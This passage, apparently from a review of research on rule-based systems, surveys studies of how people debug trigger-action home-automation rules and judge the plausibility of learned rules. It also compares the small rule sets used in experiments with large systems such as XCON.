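McCall and colleagues surveyed 447 people about the skills needed to use checking tools, such as stating a policy for the home and spotting troublesome patterns in rules. Over 90% of participants wrote a suitable policy for some scenarios, but nobody did for others. Participants also didn't necessarily object to the patterns that the tools flag as problems. Similarly, experts had reasons for some of the anomalies in ONCOCIN.

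Stating the desired result may still be easier than writing the rules. In a user study of AutoTap, a program that turns desired properties into rules, novices made significantly fewer mistakes when they described what they wanted than when they wrote rules. *Empowering End Users in Debugging Trigger-Action Rules* (Corno, De Russis and Monge Roffarello, 2019) reports that simulating their rules step by step helped participants find and understand problems. That study was exploratory and had only 15 participants, but stepping through the rules also made the cold room and the pump understandable.

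Few researchers have studied how people repair trigger-action rules. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues describe *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs* as the first empirical study of the whole debugging process, although home-automation rules had already been popular for years.

### Finding a rule convincing

People can believe a rule even if they can't predict what it does in combination with others, and they can also use a rule correctly without believing it. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) define one model as more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases, and as more plausible if people are more likely to accept it.

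One program generated rules to explain why some cities have a high quality of living. People found it convincing that a city had hosted the Summer Olympics. They found a rule requiring at least one music record made in the city and at least 22 companies or organisations less convincing, although both rules are easy to apply.

Machine-learning researchers often assume that people prefer short rules. To test this, Fürnkranz and colleagues collected about 3,000 judgments from 390 people online. Most of the material was pairs of learned rules, one short and one long, that applied to a similar number of cases. The rules were about traffic deaths, quality of living, films and poisonous mushrooms. Participants rated on a five-point scale which rule in each pair was more plausible. They showed no general preference for the shorter rule, and in two of the four topics they somewhat preferred the longer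 one.

Participants in this study didn't have to apply the rules. The instructions told them that they needn't check whether the rules were correct, and the researchers had picked topics on which most people couldn't tell. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the finding that extra lines slow readers down, since a condition can make a rule sound better informed while also giving readers more to check.

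Some people may also misread the "and" that joins a rule's conditions, though Kliegr found only limited evidence of this in his doctoral thesis. For example, someone might take "applicants who are over 60 and own a home" to include all applicants over 60 as well as all applicants who own a home. They would then think that each added condition makes the rule cover more people, when it actually makes the rule cover fewer. Kliegr concluded that more concise rules would reduce many of the biases he studied, even though people don't particularly prefer them.

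Judging plausibility still helps people find errors. Lage and colleagues recall a model, described by Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that associated asthma with a lower risk of death from pneumonia. The data did show this pattern, because hospitals treated pneumonia patients with asthma more aggressively. The model was easy enough to understand that people who knew some medicine could see the danger of using it to decide who needed treatment. But they could judge this one suspicious relationship by itself, whereas the cold room's heating flickers even though each of its four rules is plausible.

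Asking people how hard a model is to use seems to work better than asking whether it convinces them. In the alien experiments, ratings of difficulty mostly followed response times. Lage and colleagues warn that this may be specific to Mechanical Turk, where workers also lose money when a question takes longer.

### Twelve rules and six thousand

The rule sets in these experiments were much smaller than many of those in use. Lage and colleagues used at most ten lines and Lakkaraju and colleagues twelve rules, while XCON had 6,200 rules. If each additional rule kept adding about a second, answering one question about XCON would take nearly two hours. Nobody would read XCON that way, and an experienced maintainer would know where to look, so the estimate mainly shows how far these experiments were from testing the systems that caused the most trouble.

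Some other rule sets are closer in size to those tested in experiments. A home may have only a few automation rules, so the experiments on door locks and triggers used rule sets of fairly realistic size. One of SupRB's models of concrete strength has only about twice as many rules as the Stanford students read, although the students never had to combine formulas.

None of these experiments varied the length of a chain, so they don't show how quickly people lose track as one rule triggers another. The alien rules needed one intermediate step, a named concept between the facts and the answer. Following the pump through eight cycles means comparing four rules with a changing message list eight times. Researchers could easily give people those four rules and ask whether pressing stop at cycle 3 turns off the pump.
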